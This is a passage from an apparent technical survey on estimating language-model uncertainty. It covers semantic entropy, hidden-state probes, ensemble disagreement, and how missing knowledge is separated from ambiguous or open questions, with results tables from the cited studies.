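where x is the question and the sum runs over the groups c. To get p(c | x), one can add up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in a group and rescale so that the groups sum to 1. The discrete version just uses the fraction of samples in each group, so it also works on models that don't reveal their probabilities.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1931 and one means 1923. The discrete semantic entropy is

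0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.90 nats,

or 1.30 bits. Ten answers with one meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the most that ten samples can give. If the model had worded all ten answers differently, entropy over wordings would also be 2.30, hiding the fact that six of them agree.

The score's accuracy depends on how accurately the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping by hand on 300 model answers and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report one failure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When they asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when BSkyB's digital service launched, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The year doesn't entail the exact date, so the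 algorithm put these answers in separate groups, and the score was high even though they don't conflict.

### Which errors it finds

Researchers usually judge semantic entropy by whether it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. With OPT-30B, an early open-weight model from Meta, Kuhn and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

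Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on five question sets with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy over wordings scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the final hidden state to predict correctness scored 0.687. P(True), in which the model is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether one of them is true, scored 0.698. They call the errors that semantic entropy finds "confabulations", meaning answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that another random seed would give a different one. The word has a different meaning in "confabulated report", which concerns a model's statements about its own internal state.

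Those models are now old, but the method is still a standard baseline. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) proposes a way to group answers that takes less compute, and reports that the original version scores between 0.67 and 0.83 on five question sets with Falcon-7B-Instruct.

The method's main weakness is that it misses consistent mistakes, as Farquhar already warned in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the work. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly it misses them. They sampled 15 answers per question and separated errors that the model repeated every time from errors that varied. They then used trivia and science questions to test several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

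| Detector | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Correctness probe, tested on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Correctness probe, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy can score below 0.5 because a repeated error has almost no entropy, while some right answers vary a little, so it ranks the errors as more certain. The performance of the probes, which read hidden states, drops much less. Hidden states therefore contain some information about repeated errors that is missing from output variance, though a probe could get it by recognising the kinds of question that a model tends to get wrong.

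The problem persists in larger models. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The weakness is also severe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.58 on this set, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained on correctness.

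### Predicting the spread from one hidden state

Computing semantic entropy takes about ten sampled answers per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether it could be estimated from a single hidden state instead. For each question, they had the model write its most likely answer and saved the hidden states at every layer. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, choosing the threshold that made the scores within each group as similar as possible. The probe was a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and converts it into a probability that the entropy is high. The labels didn't depend on whether the answers were correct, so the probe could be trained without knowing the right answers.

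They used hidden states from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and from the last token of the finished answer. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers, and Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B also wrote full sentences.

For short answers, probes at the end of the answer predicted the label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. Later layers generally worked better. For full-sentence answers, the best layer was more often in the middle, perhaps because the last layers mostly encode the next word, which may have little to do with the answer as a whole.

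Probes on the last token of the prompt did only slightly worse. The hidden state there determines the probabilities of the first token of the answer. When answers are short, that token often settles the whole answer, so a probe could do well just by measuring how spread out those probabilities are. The probes also worked when answers were full sentences, which is a better test because many sentences begin with a word like "The" whatever the answer is.

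A probe can also succeed by detecting the type of question. Kossen and colleagues found very high probe scores for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, even in early layers, and traced them to the dataset's many yes/no questions. These questions tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers, so a probe can predict the label fairly well just by detecting them.

To check for such shortcuts, they added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe was trained only on prompts without passages, but its predicted probabilities of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend only on the question's topic or wording. It might still respond to the presence of any passage, which an irrelevant passage of the same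 length would help test.

Question difficulty is a harder confound to remove. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), a probe trained to predict the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's answers gives higher values for harder maths problems. A good entropy probe should do this, but so would a probe that had only learned to recognise hard problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines this problem for probes that predict correctness. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a measure of question difficulty when the test compared answers to different questions. But they could still be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

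### Entropy labels against correctness labels

Kossen and colleagues also trained probes on whether the model's answer was correct, then compared how well the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers. When both were tested on the question sets used in training, the correctness probes did better at most layers of Llama-2-7B on every set except Natural Questions. Across all the models, the two kinds were about equal, with average differences of at most 0.03 AUROC in either direction.

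On question sets the probes had not been trained on, the entropy probes did better for every model. Their average lead was 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama-2-7B and 6.2 for Llama-3-70B. For Llama-2-70B, it was 7.9 in one answer format and 2.2 in the other. Neither kind of probe matched semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to find in hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world and on noisy labels. In support, they found that probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness on familiar question sets. They also suggest that correctness probes learn shortcuts that hold for only one question set, such as which topics the model is good at. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

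Probes can still predict correctness before the model starts answering. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone. The signal may be weaker in models that reason at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes on hidden states from before the response predict a model's success rate less well at a high reasoning setting. This is to be expected, since a long chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to change course.

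### The same score for different reasons

The probe results show that before these models answer, they encode a good deal about how much their answers would vary in meaning, which is first-order uncertainty. Even if the sampled answers matched the model's probabilities exactly, semantic entropy would have the same value for some cases that call for quite different responses.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
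|---|---|---|
| How will a fair coin land? | 5 heads, 5 tails | 0.69 nats |
| Does "kichwa" mean head or tail, for a model that has no information about the word? | 5 head, 5 tail | 0.69 nats |
| A fact the model has learned | 10 right | 0 nats |
| A misconception the model has learned | 10 wrong in the same way | 0 nats |

Researchers don't agree on what kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) equates it with aleatoric uncertainty over meanings. This fits the standard decomposition, because with only one model there is no disagreement between predictors, so all the entropy falls in the term that conventionally measures aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues say their analysis doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but they also attribute the errors they detect to missing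 knowledge.

That description is reasonable for trivia, where most questions have one accepted answer and a model whose answers vary usually doesn't know it. But when a question has several good answers, variation doesn't imply ignorance, and estimators of this kind do badly on ambiguous questions, as the next section explains.

A semantic entropy probe has the same problem because of its labels. The coin question and the "kichwa" question would both be labeled "high", so the probe isn't trained to separate them. But their hidden states could still differ. The probe may even mainly detect missing knowledge, since that probably caused most of the high entropy in its training data. Kossen and colleagues suggest something similar, that the probes may pick up a failure to gather relevant facts about the question. One could test this by running a trained probe on open questions with equally high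 entropy. The probe should give them low scores if it detects missing knowledge and high scores if it detects spread in the answers.

Estimating semantic entropy from fewer samples adds a second layer of uncertainty that is easy to mistake for the model's own. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start with a belief about how the model's probability is divided among meanings and update it after each sample. They needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues to detect errors equally well. Their estimate was useful even after one sample, partly because it also uses the probability the model gave to the sampled answer.

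Their belief is a distribution over distributions, which is the mathematical form of second-order uncertainty. However, it describes an observer's uncertainty about the model. Sampling the model thousands of times would remove almost all of that uncertainty without giving the model any more information about "kichwa".

### Is it only clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that semantic entropy and most competing methods only sort a model's outputs into groups, without reference to the truth. Semantic entropy does this explicitly, while other methods link similar answers in a graph and estimate how many separate groups it contains. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) similarly describes most of these methods as comparing answers in pairs and then combining the comparisons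 into one score. Because neither step checks the answers against the outside world, Chen and colleagues conclude that the scores measure consistency and will miss any error the model makes consistently.

They also object that the scores depend on arbitrary choices, such as the sampling temperature and the threshold for treating two answers as equivalent. As evidence that the methods don't measure the same thing, they listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of science questions. The overlap between lists, meaning the number of questions on both divided by the number on at least one, was 0.13 for semantic entropy and a graph method, and 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True). Two random lists of that size would have an overlap of about 0.05, and two good measures of the same internal quantity should overlap far more than these methods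 did.

The argument is less convincing for P(True), in which the model judges a single answer and doesn't group answers. Chen and colleagues call P(True) implicit clustering because the hidden states behind high and low scores form separate groups when plotted. But many properties that a probe can decode would also produce separate groups.

The best reply to the critique is that consistency predicts correctness on many tasks, as the results of Kuhn and Farquhar show. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) supports this reply but also shows its limits. The study covers 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions on competition maths and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It measures consistency as the share of 50 samples that give the most common answer. Consistency correlated positively with correctness in all twelve comparisons, but the rank correlations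 were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Reasoning before answering makes wrong answers rarer but more likely to match, so the errors that remain are harder to detect from disagreement. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Averaged over the comparisons, reasoning cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%.

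Chen and colleagues accept that the scores look good on average but argue that easy cases produce most of that success. This is a serious objection to using the scores as a safety filter, because a good average doesn't help a user who relies on one repeated error. It matters less for the study of what models represent, because if a model has settled on a falsehood, its uncertainty really is low, and an accurate measure of it should be low too. Chen and colleagues grant that measuring a model's belief is valuable for research, even if it makes a poor safeguard.

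They exempt three kinds of method from the critique. Token-level scores, such as the entropy of next-token probabilities, involve no grouping but work poorly on free-form answers. Probes trained on correctness use labels from outside the model. Ensembles compare the answers of separately trained models, so they can reveal disagreement that repeated samples from one model would never show.

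## Does disagreement between models isolate missing knowledge?

Comparing several models might distinguish the coin toss from "kichwa", which repeatedly sampling one model can't do. If ten separately trained models all give heads a probability of 0.5, the split probably comes from the coin's randomness. But if five of them put nearly all their probability on "kichwa" meaning head and the other five put it on tail, the split comes from missing knowledge. Ensemble disagreement, the mutual-information term in the decomposition of entropy, is high for the word and zero for the coin.

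This works only if ignorance leads the models to different guesses. If all ten give "head" and "tail" 0.5 each, their disagreement is zero, as it is for the coin.

### Separately trained models and cheaper substitutes

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why models might disagree when they lack knowledge. Training pushes every model towards the true distribution, so models that have learned it make the same predictions. Models that haven't learned it tend to settle on different solutions because they started from different random weights. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Malinin and Gales used mutual information between models to measure "knowledge uncertainty" in generated text.

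Training a large language model several times is expensive, so most researchers make variants of one trained model instead. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) attaches several low-rank adapters to one frozen model. It runs every generated text through all the adapters, computes their disagreement at each token and averages over the most uncertain positions. Researchers can also draw slightly different weights from a distribution centred on the trained ones. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses this method and a version that varies only the prompt.

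Sharing training between models saves compute but makes them disagree much less. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small character-level models that shared the first part of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders. By their fitted curve, models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement found between fully independent models, and models that separate for only the last tenth lose about 82%. In tests starting from a checkpoint five-eighths of the way through training, pairs of adapters disagreed only a quarter to half as much as pairs of models with all their weights retrained. Low disagreement in an adapter ensemble may therefore reflect shared training more than knowledge of the answer.

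The cheapest substitute needs only one model. If tiny changes to the weights would change an answer's probability a lot, the training data presumably did little to fix that probability. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, estimate this sensitivity with a method from *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026):

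Var_θ[p(y | x, θ)] ≈ ‖∇_θ p(y | x, θ)‖².

The gradient ∇_θ p lists how fast the probability p changes with each weight. If the weights vary independently with the same small variance, the variance of p is proportional to the sum of the squares of these rates.

Grünefeld and colleagues tested five Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on school maths problems and logic puzzles. Throughout each model's written reasoning, they computed the estimate for both the next token and the model's eventual answer. When that answer was wrong, the estimate was higher for the individual steps, as expected, but lower for the answer itself. They suggest that the models took poorly supported steps to a wrong answer that was still close to their training data. If so, low epistemic uncertainty about an answer does not indicate that the answer is right.

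The estimate also depends on first-order uncertainty. When a question has two possible answers, the gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Two questions whose log-odds are equally sensitive to the weights can therefore get very different scores only because the model is evenly split on one and nearly certain about the other.

### Errors that models share

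Even fully independent models usually learn from similar text, and they can all learn the same mistake. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give an exact account of what disagreement misses:

average error of the members = disagreement + error of the pooled prediction.

Error here means how much worse a prediction is, on average, than the true distribution would be. The pooled prediction comes from averaging the members' log-probabilities and rescaling, and disagreement is how much lower its error is than the members' average error. With this kind of pooling, disagreement depends only on the predictions, so it can be computed without knowing the truth. The members' average error is at least as large as their disagreement, but it has no upper limit because the pooled prediction could be wrong by any amount. The pooled prediction's error includes cases where all the members favor the same wrong answer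 and cases where they all spread probability across answers for lack of knowledge.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts by comparing models from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families that differ only in random seed, along with similar-sized pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Both parts shrank as models grew, but disagreement shrank more slowly, so its share of the total error rose. Extrapolating their curves to a trillion parameters still gives a share of only 13% to 33%, depending on the family. These figures depend on the unknown loss of a perfect predictor, and varying that loss within the range that fits their data widens the estimates to between 10% and 42%. Even at 42%, disagreement would miss more than half of what the models don't know.

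*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states the same limit in Bayesian terms. Mutual information meaningfully measures epistemic uncertainty only if the assumed prior and likelihood are well specified. A group of models that all exclude the truth violates that condition.

### Varying the question instead of the model

Hou and colleagues reverse the method by keeping one model and varying the question. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, and the model under study answers each clarified version. The decomposition then has the clarification c where it previously had the choice of model:

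H[y | x] = I[y; c | x] + E_c H[y | x, c].

The two terms also swap meanings, so disagreement between answers to different clarifications now estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty left after clarification estimates epistemic uncertainty. Take the question "Who is the president of this country?" with two equally likely clarifications, each naming a different country. If the model puts all its probability on a different name for each country, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all from the ambiguity. If it still splits its probability between names after the country is specified, the method counts the remaining entropy as missing knowledge.

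They tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels which questions are ambiguous. Disagreement between the answers to clarified versions of a question identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. Using the dataset's own clarifications raised it to 0.898, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the clarifications. They also varied the worked examples in the prompt and treated the results as an ensemble, whose aleatoric term scored 0.536, close to guessing. Every member of that ensemble was the same GPT-3.5, so the result is only weak evidence about separately trained models.

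The leftover term is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it estimates epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguous input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they concentrate on the ambiguity term. The question "How will a fair coin land?" needs no clarification, so the method would count the whole bit of uncertainty as missing knowledge, even though the outcome is random.

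Later methods refine that term. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) grades how similar answers are instead of sorting them into groups, so "extremely high" and "somewhat high" can count as partly alike. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the ambiguity among phrases in the question. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", learning that the man is a robber all but rules out a riverbank, so clarifying "the man in the suit" also clarifies "the bank". The method therefore averages each phrase's contribution over every combination of other phrases that could already be clear.

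A more basic objection is that the model's answers depend on its knowledge as well as on the question. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) describes two ways in which ignorance can distort an estimate of ambiguity. Suppose someone asks who won "the championship" in 2024 without naming the sport. A model that knows only one winner may give that name for every sport, which makes the question look clear. A clear question can also look ambiguous if two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording leads the model to different answers.

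One test for leakage kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. The estimate of a question's ambiguity should stay the same, but on AmbigQA smaller models detected ambiguity less well than larger ones from the same family, by up to 4.2 AUROC points for Claude 4.5. The gaps were less consistent on image questions and database queries. Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from the same answers also correlated, with coefficients of up to about 0.5. This correlation is weaker evidence of leakage than the model comparison, because ambiguous questions could also be harder.

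Nahum and colleagues propose measuring ambiguity without using the model's answers. Their method groups clarifications of the question by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. In 62% of 32 comparisons, leaving out the answers significantly weakened the correlation with epistemic uncertainty. Averaged over the three datasets, the method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for the best method that used answers, and it required much less computation. But neither figure is high, and the method measures only whether the question has several readings, not whether the model knows the answer to any of them.

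### What happens when several answers are correct

Some questions have several correct answers however carefully one words them. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether estimators of epistemic uncertainty still work on such questions. They write p* for the true distribution over answers and p for the model's, and split the total uncertainty as

H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

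The first term, the entropy of the true distribution, is aleatoric uncertainty. The second, KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y)/p(y)], is zero if the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as they diverge. Tomov and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty, but it is the model's actual error, which can be large even when the model has no uncertainty about p.

#### Why one correct answer makes the problem easy

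If only one answer is correct, p* gives it a probability of 1 and the error is −ln p(correct answer). A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers therefore has an error of at least 0.69 nats, whichever answer is right. More generally, high entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the correct one. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small error, because the model may be sure of the wrong answer. But if its average error is small, it can't often be confidently wrong.

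This argument also applies to ensembles, because their disagreement can't exceed the entropy of their average prediction. High disagreement therefore implies high entropy, which implies a large error when there is one correct answer.

These links no longer hold when several answers can be correct. For any prediction p over K possible answers, the true distribution could be p itself, which makes the error zero, or one that makes the error at least ln K. Nothing computed from p alone can show which is the case.

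Tomov and colleagues give a similar counterexample for ensembles, in which each member is certain of a different answer and all the answers are actually equally likely. The members disagree as much as possible, yet their average prediction exactly matches the true probabilities.

The counterexample is less damaging than it looks, because it involves only the error of the average prediction. If the truth is 50/50, the average of the 99/1 and 1/99 predictors has no error, but each predictor has an error of 2.33 bits. By the equation of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, high disagreement always implies a large average error among the members, whether or not the question is ambiguous. Low disagreement does not guarantee a small error. The ensemble's second-order uncertainty was also real, since its members disagreed about the right probabilities and only their average happened to be correct.

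#### Building questions with known distributions

To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p*. They started from AmbigQA and MAQA, two sets of questions with several answers, and had GPT-4.1 mini reword them to ask for exactly one. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and one of the answers, and used another model to check that the passages stated the fact. They used each answer's share of the passages as its reference probability.

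For the fire triangle, they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For a princess in *Frozen*, the probabilities were 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. They discarded any question with an answer that never appeared, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

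Using the counts assumes that a model trained on unlimited text would reproduce the frequencies in that text. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this for language models.

#### The scores

They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-14B. These three models also formed the ensemble. The score is the probability that, given two questions, an estimator ranks the one with the larger error higher. As with AUROC, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The questions with one correct answer came from TriviaQA.

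| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement between the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

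Disagreement was among the best estimators on TriviaQA and no better than guessing on MAQA. Scores on AmbigQA were slightly higher than on MAQA, largely because many of its questions have one dominant answer. On ambiguous questions, every estimator did worse as the entropy of p* rose, and some fell below 0.5 on the most ambiguous ones. A model that gives a wide spread of answers to those questions is more likely to have matched p* than one that answers confidently.

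The contrast was sharper in larger models. The score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.93 with the 27-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the answers and their guesses vary widely, so entropy still indicates ignorance. A large model more often spreads its probability because it knows several correct answers.

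#### What the probes found

The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, and learned to predict the error. Tomov and colleagues' conclusion that hidden states capture nothing beyond the model's answer distribution is stronger than their results support. On MAQA, the linear probe scored slightly higher than semantic entropy, iterative prompting and ensemble disagreement for all six models. When they trained probes only to separate large errors from small ones, AUROC was 0.64 to 0.71 on the ambiguous questions, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. The MAQA probes also trained on only about 300 questions in each round, very few for vectors with thousands of numbers.

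The probe's target can also be high when the model isn't missing any knowledge. A model that always answers "Elsa" is correct every time and may have learned that Anna is a princess too. But because the reference distribution gives Anna 0.33, and the method assigns a probability of 0.01 to answers the model never gives, the model's error is about 0.89 nats. The probe experiments count anything above 0.69 as a large error. This problem is likely to affect instruction-tuned models most, since they gave a single answer to most questions even when several were correct. Part of what the benchmark counts as missing knowledge may therefore be a tendency to repeat the most common answer.

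The experiment shows that when a question has several answers, familiar estimators fail to predict how far a model's answers are from Wikipedia frequencies. It doesn't show whether hidden states distinguish a question with several answers from one whose answer the model doesn't know, because no probe had to tell the two apart.

### Questions sorted by the source of uncertainty

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) avoids the problem with "Elsa" by accepting any valid answer. Its dataset, which GPT-5 wrote and people checked, contains 539 sets of three questions, with each set on a single topic. The first question in each set has one correct answer, so uncertainty about it should come from missing knowledge. The second has several correct answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, as in "When was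 that building constructed?", so the right response is to ask what the person means.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of the same three models that Tomov and colleagues used. The models correctly answered 65% to 69% of the single-answer questions and 71% to 77% of the questions with several answers. On ambiguous questions, the models mostly picked one reading and answered without asking for clarification.

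Every type of uncertainty score correlated more strongly with response quality on questions with one correct answer than on other kinds of question. The best method also depended on the source of the uncertainty. Methods that combine token probabilities with agreement between samples did best on single-answer questions, while token probabilities alone could do better when several answers were valid. Stated confidence did well at detecting ambiguous questions, especially for Qwen2.5-14B. The failure that Tomov and colleagues found therefore isn't due only to their reference frequencies, at least for methods that use a single model. Goloburda and colleagues didn't test ensembles.

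The three questions in each set share a topic, so the dataset could also help test probes for the different sources of uncertainty. But their wording differs, so a probe could identify many questions of the second kind from phrases like "name one of".

### Disagreement is not a state of one model

Suppose one model gives "head" a probability of 0.99 as the meaning of "kichwa" and another gives it 0.01. The models disagree strongly, but each is almost certain whether "head" is correct, and neither needs to contain any sign of doubt. Because disagreement is a property of the pair, an observer who compares the models can learn something that neither represents.

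The gradient-based estimate comes from a single model, but the model doesn't compute it while answering. It requires a separate backward pass to measure how the output would change if the weights were different. Like disagreement between models, it is evidence about a model's internal representation only if it can be predicted from that model's hidden states.

They might. Separately trained models probably disagree most about obscure facts, and a model's hidden states could mark a name as unfamiliar even while its output settles on one answer. Some evidence that a trained network's features can support such predictions comes from Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, who add a small network called an epinet to a large one. As *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes it, the combined output is

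f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z),

where μ(x) is the large network's prediction, φ(x) is a set of its internal features, and σ is the epinet. The extra input z is random. Each value of z gives a different prediction for the same question, so drawing many values imitates an ensemble.

Osband and colleagues evaluate epinets on joint predictions of several answers, for the same reason that the pair test uses two coin tosses. They report that a conventional network with an epinet outperforms ensembles of hundreds of networks while using far less computation. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that epinets also gave image classifiers a large advantage in joint predictions, including over an ensemble.

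Training the epinet leaves the large network's features unchanged, so any information the epinet learns to extract from them was already there. However, part of the epinet consists of fixed random functions that supply variation before any training, and in the 2023 version these also take the original input directly. Good joint predictions therefore don't show that the features alone contain the uncertainty. They also don't show that the large network uses it, since the epinet is a separate addition.

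*Dist2ill* (2025) uses distillation to train one language model to reproduce the predictions of a Bayesian one, so that a single pass yields an uncertainty estimate that would otherwise require many samples of the Bayesian model's weights. This can show that a single network is able to learn such estimates, but not that ordinary training produces them, because distillation changes the model's weights. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes another approach, which trains a second model to predict the first one's error directly. That error includes mistakes that an ensemble's members share, so it is not a measure of their disagreement.

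Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared disagreement with a probe. They used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth and tested how well different scores predicted the smaller models' errors at each token. In the larger models they tested, disagreement predicted these errors better than either entropy or a linear probe on one member's hidden states. This suggests that disagreement contains information that a linear probe can't easily read from a single model. But the probe was trained to predict error rather than disagreement, and on only about 1,500 token positions in each public family, so its result doesn't show whether hidden states predict disagreement.

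Researchers could test that directly with the Pythia, DataDecide or Delphi models that differ only in random seed. They would measure how much the models disagree at each token, then train a probe to predict that disagreement from one model's hidden states, comparing only tokens where that model's output has similar entropy. If the probe succeeded, the hidden states would contain information about where training runs disagree that the model's output entropy doesn't capture. They would also have to check that the probe wasn't just recognising rare words, where the models may disagree most.

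## Can probes tell missing knowledge from an open question?

A probe needs labelled examples of missing knowledge and of open questions to learn the difference, and ordinary text has no such labels. Ahdritz and colleagues created labels by using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. Their copying test, described earlier, did only moderately well on these labels. Probes on hidden states did much better, though it is harder to work out what they detect.

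### A larger model as the answer key

Their example is Vänern, a lake in Sweden. A model unsure what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in" is missing a fact, but a model unsure what follows "Vänern is" may not be missing anything, because many continuations are reasonable. As in the copying test, the small model's uncertainty counted as epistemic when a larger model from the same family was nearly certain of the next token, and as aleatoric when both were unsure.

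Most of the experiments paired LLaMA 7B as the small model with LLaMA 30B or 65B as the large one. Another paired Pythia 1.4B with Pythia 12B. The main dataset was about 71,600 Wikipedia articles, all too new to be in LLaMA's training data. With older articles, a large model can be certain simply because it has memorised the text, and the small model's hidden states couldn't reveal that.

Much of the design is meant to prevent the probe from using shortcuts. The most obvious shortcut is the small model's entropy, since the large model's entropy is usually high on the same tokens. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore used only tokens where the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band, as they did for the copying test. The band was usually 2 to 3 bits, the entropy of a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens.

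A probe could also rely on the preceding token. Models are often unsure after a full stop, for example, because a new sentence can start in many ways. For each preceding token, the researchers discarded examples from the larger class at random until the two classes were about equal. If "by" came before 900 epistemic tokens and 300 aleatoric ones, they would keep about 300 of each.

They started with an easy version of the task that leaves a gap between the classes. They labeled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits and aleatoric if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's, and dropped the tokens in between. A linear probe then predicted the label from the small model's hidden state at a middle layer, just before the token. The table gives AUROC for probes trained only on Wikipedia.

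| Test text | LLaMA 7B and 30B | LLaMA 7B and 65B | Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Small model's entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.54–0.59 |
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer forums) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.53–0.58 |
| EuroParl (European Parliament debates in many languages) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.51–0.55 |

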